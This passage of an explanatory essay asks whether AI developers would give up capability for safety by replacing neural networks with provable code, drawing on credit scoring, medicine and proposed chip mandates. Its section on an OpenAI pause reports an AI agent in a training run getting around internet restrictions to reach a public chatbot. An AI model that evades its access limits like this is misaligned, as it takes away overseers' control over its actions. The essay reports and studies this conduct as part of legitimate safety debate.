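Two things weaken this argument. The made-up figures assume that customers mainly want capability, but some care more about other things. Alignment also doesn't always reduce performance. OpenAI found that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the smaller model was trained to do what they asked. But InstructGPT's training made existing abilities easier to use, whereas distillation would probably remove some, so this result is weak evidence of how customers would respond to distilled code.

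### Would controllable tools be enough?

Tegmark argues that society can get most of what it wants from AI without the most general systems. In his 2025 talk, he said that people who want to cure cancer or travel to the stars can do "so much of that with controllable tool AI" if they take the time to work out how.

Hubinger had examined a similar idea, called *microscope AI*. Researchers train a network to predict some data, use interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and give that knowledge to people to help them make better decisions. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, nobody deploys the network as an agent. Hubinger considers whether microscope AI can perform competitively to be perhaps the biggest question about it. He thinks it could work well for a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, because paying a human to make them is cheap compared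 with what is at stake. He thinks it would be no use for fine motor control, or for small decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much.

Because a program can make a billion small decisions a day, distilled code would fill part of that gap, but only where somebody can write the rule down. That excludes most of what a household robot or an office assistant does.

Tegmark's claim is more plausible for science. Hubinger points out that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding, could bring huge economic gains without any general agent. But a tool for such problems doesn't have to be code. A neural network that only predicts protein shapes is already much easier to control than an agent with internet access, so the argument supports narrow AI more than it supports distilling AI into code.

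It also concerns benefits to humanity, while a developer deciding what to release looks at its own sales. Competition makes delay hard to accept. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which sorts a method's possible disadvantages into performance, cost and date, observes that a slow method is more practical if AI changes the world gradually. The cost of a given ability is falling 13-fold a year, so few developers would describe change in their market as gradual.

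### Could reliability pay for the loss?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety work may improve a product enough to outweigh its drawbacks. The verified code at Firefox and Amazon offers some support, but it did the same job as the code it replaced, so it doesn't show whether developers would accept a loss of capability.

If code does less than the network it replaces, its reliability has to be worth more than the lost capability. Suppose switching to code would cost a company $50 million a year in sales, and the network has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs the company $2 billion. The expected loss from failures is $20 million a year, so the company should keep the network. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $60 million a year and the company should switch.

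Now suppose the failure does $20 billion of damage, but the company would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion. At a 1% chance, the expected damage is $200 million a year, four times what switching would cost, but the company's own expected loss is still only $20 million. Reliability is therefore a good commercial reason for the company to avoid ordinary failures, such as outages and security holes, because it pays for those in full, but a weak reason to avoid the disasters Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, since other people would bear most of the cost.

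### What lenders have accepted

Credit scoring is the best-known large-scale commercial use of readable models. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

A scorecard makes this easy. Say an applicant needs 90 points and gets 77:

| Characteristic | Points received | Most points possible | Points lost |
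|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| Late payments | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 50 | 5 |

The lender can report that the applicant was using too much of their credit and had paid late, and both reasons come directly from the calculation that produced the refusal.

But lenders gave up little accuracy for this, since readable models predict about as well as black boxes on data like FICO's. The duty to give reasons also applies to every lender in the country, so no lender loses customers to a domestic rival that ignores it. Lending therefore shows that companies will use readable models when they lose almost no performance and the law makes readability useful, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large loss.

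The law doesn't require a lender to use a readable model either, only to give reasons for its decisions. A lender can use a black box and a separate program that estimates which inputs mattered most. Rudin's main objection to these estimates is that they can be wrong about what the model did, but they let a lender that prefers a black box keep using it.

### The argument in medicine

In medicine, readable models can lose more accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether readability is worth the loss. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares three positions.

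The most common practice is to use a black box and explain its predictions afterwards, often with a heat map meant to mark the parts of a scan that mattered. In 2018, researchers compared heat maps from a trained network with maps from one with random weights. The maps were often nearly the same, so they can't have depended much on what the trained network had learned.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that AI doesn't need to be explainable. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody understands, as long as trials show they help, and London would judge AI by the same standard. According to Grote, many medical professionals agree, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts machine learning models in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray devices.

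Grote replies that a drug usually works about as well in the next hospital as it did in the trial, whereas a network may not. During development, one network outperformed expert eye doctors at detecting diabetic eye disease, but in a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Several networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who can see which features a model uses has a better chance of noticing such mistakes.

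Grote therefore favours models that are interpretable by design, but he doubts that very simple ones are feasible in medicine and prefers neural networks with some readable parts. AsymMirai, the simplified mammography model, is one such network, and its five-year predictions lost about a quarter of the original model's advantage over guessing. A model that ranks patients less accurately will miss some cancers that the black box would have caught, so a hospital could reasonably reject it for safety as well as commercial reasons.

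Medical regulators allow black boxes if the evidence of their performance is good enough. Rudin's claim that readable models could be used in high-stakes decisions where black boxes could not is therefore too strong for medicine.

### A pause at OpenAI

The clearest recent example of a leading developer delaying its own work for safety is a pause at OpenAI that had nothing to do with readable models. In September 2026, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November.

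No law required this. By the exchange rate above, an 11-day delay is equivalent to a compute penalty of about 8%, slightly below the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. A tenfold compute penalty would be equivalent to a delay about 30 times as long. OpenAI also accepted a lasting restriction. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that its frontier models will no longer have internet access during training, a change that followed a series of incidents. The company hasn't quantified the effect on the models' abilities.

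So developers under commercial pressure can still accept some losses for the sake of safety. But OpenAI was responding to a failure that had just happened in its own systems, and it kept the product. Replacing its models with distilled code would mean accepting a much larger loss to prevent a failure that hasn't happened.

### Requiring proofs by law

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect developers to adopt distilled code voluntarily. They write that AI regulation shows little sign of withstanding competitive pressure, and they want hardware to enforce safety standards. Society would agree on the standards, and every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to enforce them. They compare this with drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug. As with drugs, they expect the standards to bring large investments in safety,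 because companies couldn't sell their products without meeting them.

They also think a very large expense would be justified. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they ask whether ensuring human survival is worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion. If humanity's survival did depend on their scheme, $1 trillion, about 1% of a year's output, would be cheap. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that a less expensive method would deal with most of it, would reach a different answer. And even if the expense is worthwhile for humanity, no single company would collect the benefit.

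A mandate would solve the problem of the two companies above, since both would have to switch and each would lose only $5 billion. But it would be hard to enforce. Tamper-proof chips that run only proven code don't exist yet, and Tegmark and Omohundro list the theory behind them among their open research problems. Existing chips would still run any code until they wore out. The threshold for "sufficiently powerful" would also have to keep falling. If the abilities of a leading model reach consumer graphics cards within a year, a rule for data centres alone would still let people run unproven AI at home with the abilities of the previous year's leading model.

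Whether the mandate needs international agreement depends on its purpose. A single country can set standards for what companies sell there, as the FDA does for foreign drugs, and a large market would have a lot of influence. This could keep competitors from undercutting compliant domestic firms at home. But it wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from building networks, and an AI that escaped human control abroad would be just as dangerous to the country with the rule. A national law therefore isn't enough to prevent AI from escaping human control, which is the purpose Tegmark and Omohundro care about most.

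The agreement might not have to include every country at first. Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest controlling the chips, the factories that make them and their suppliers early on. The countries where those companies operate could require checks on every chip sold. But the more those checks limited what a chip could do, the more they would encourage other countries to develop their own.

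Current US policy is far from this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those commitments include no proofs about a model's behaviour and no limits on what a chip can run.

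Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Earlier that month, Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. A rule that made American developers replace their networks with less capable code would fail that condition unless China adopted it too.

Even the comparison with drugs gives the proposal only limited support, because the FDA accepts statistical evidence from trials and doesn't demand proof that a drug is safe. It takes a similar approach to neural networks in medical devices, so a regulator for general AI might well accept extensive testing, which is much easier for developers to provide than a proof.

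### Replacing an agent or replacing its parts

Most of these obstacles apply to replacing a general agent, whose appeal is that it can take on work nobody planned for. Distilled code might never match such an agent's performance, however much a developer spent on it. Customers would notice the loss at once, and a developer that switched alone would probably lose its market. Without a mandate, a leading company would seem to have little reason to switch.

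Replacing one part of a system is a much easier decision. Google, for example, could adopt AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule without giving up any of its neural networks. The developer only has to compare the new part with the old one. If the code is worse, the developer keeps the old part and loses only the effort of trying it.

The same is true of parts that surround an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and then has a laboratory make its DNA. In their scheme, DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof that the order was safe. This check could limit the damage done by even an opaque neural agent, without making the developer's AI less capable. The burden would fall on the makers and users of the machines, a smaller and more closely supervised group than chatbot customers. The hard part would be specifying which sequences are dangerous.

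Developers can also accept a larger performance tax on systems they don't sell. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research. If that work would normally take 1% of the cost of developing a new model, making it 11 times as expensive would raise it to only 11%. He thinks a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax could be acceptable for this research, depending on how much work is needed. By the same reasoning, a developer might accept slow, verified tools for checking a new model, even if no customer would pay for them.

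Without outside pressure, developers will probably replace parts of an AI system with code only where the code is at least as good. If a company's agent handles 100 kinds of task, and programs could do 60 of them equally well at lower cost, the company would have good reason to use programs for those 60, and it might add proofs if they were cheap. It would keep the network for the other 40, where nobody can write down a rule or say exactly what a correct answer is, and where an unpredictable agent is most dangerous.
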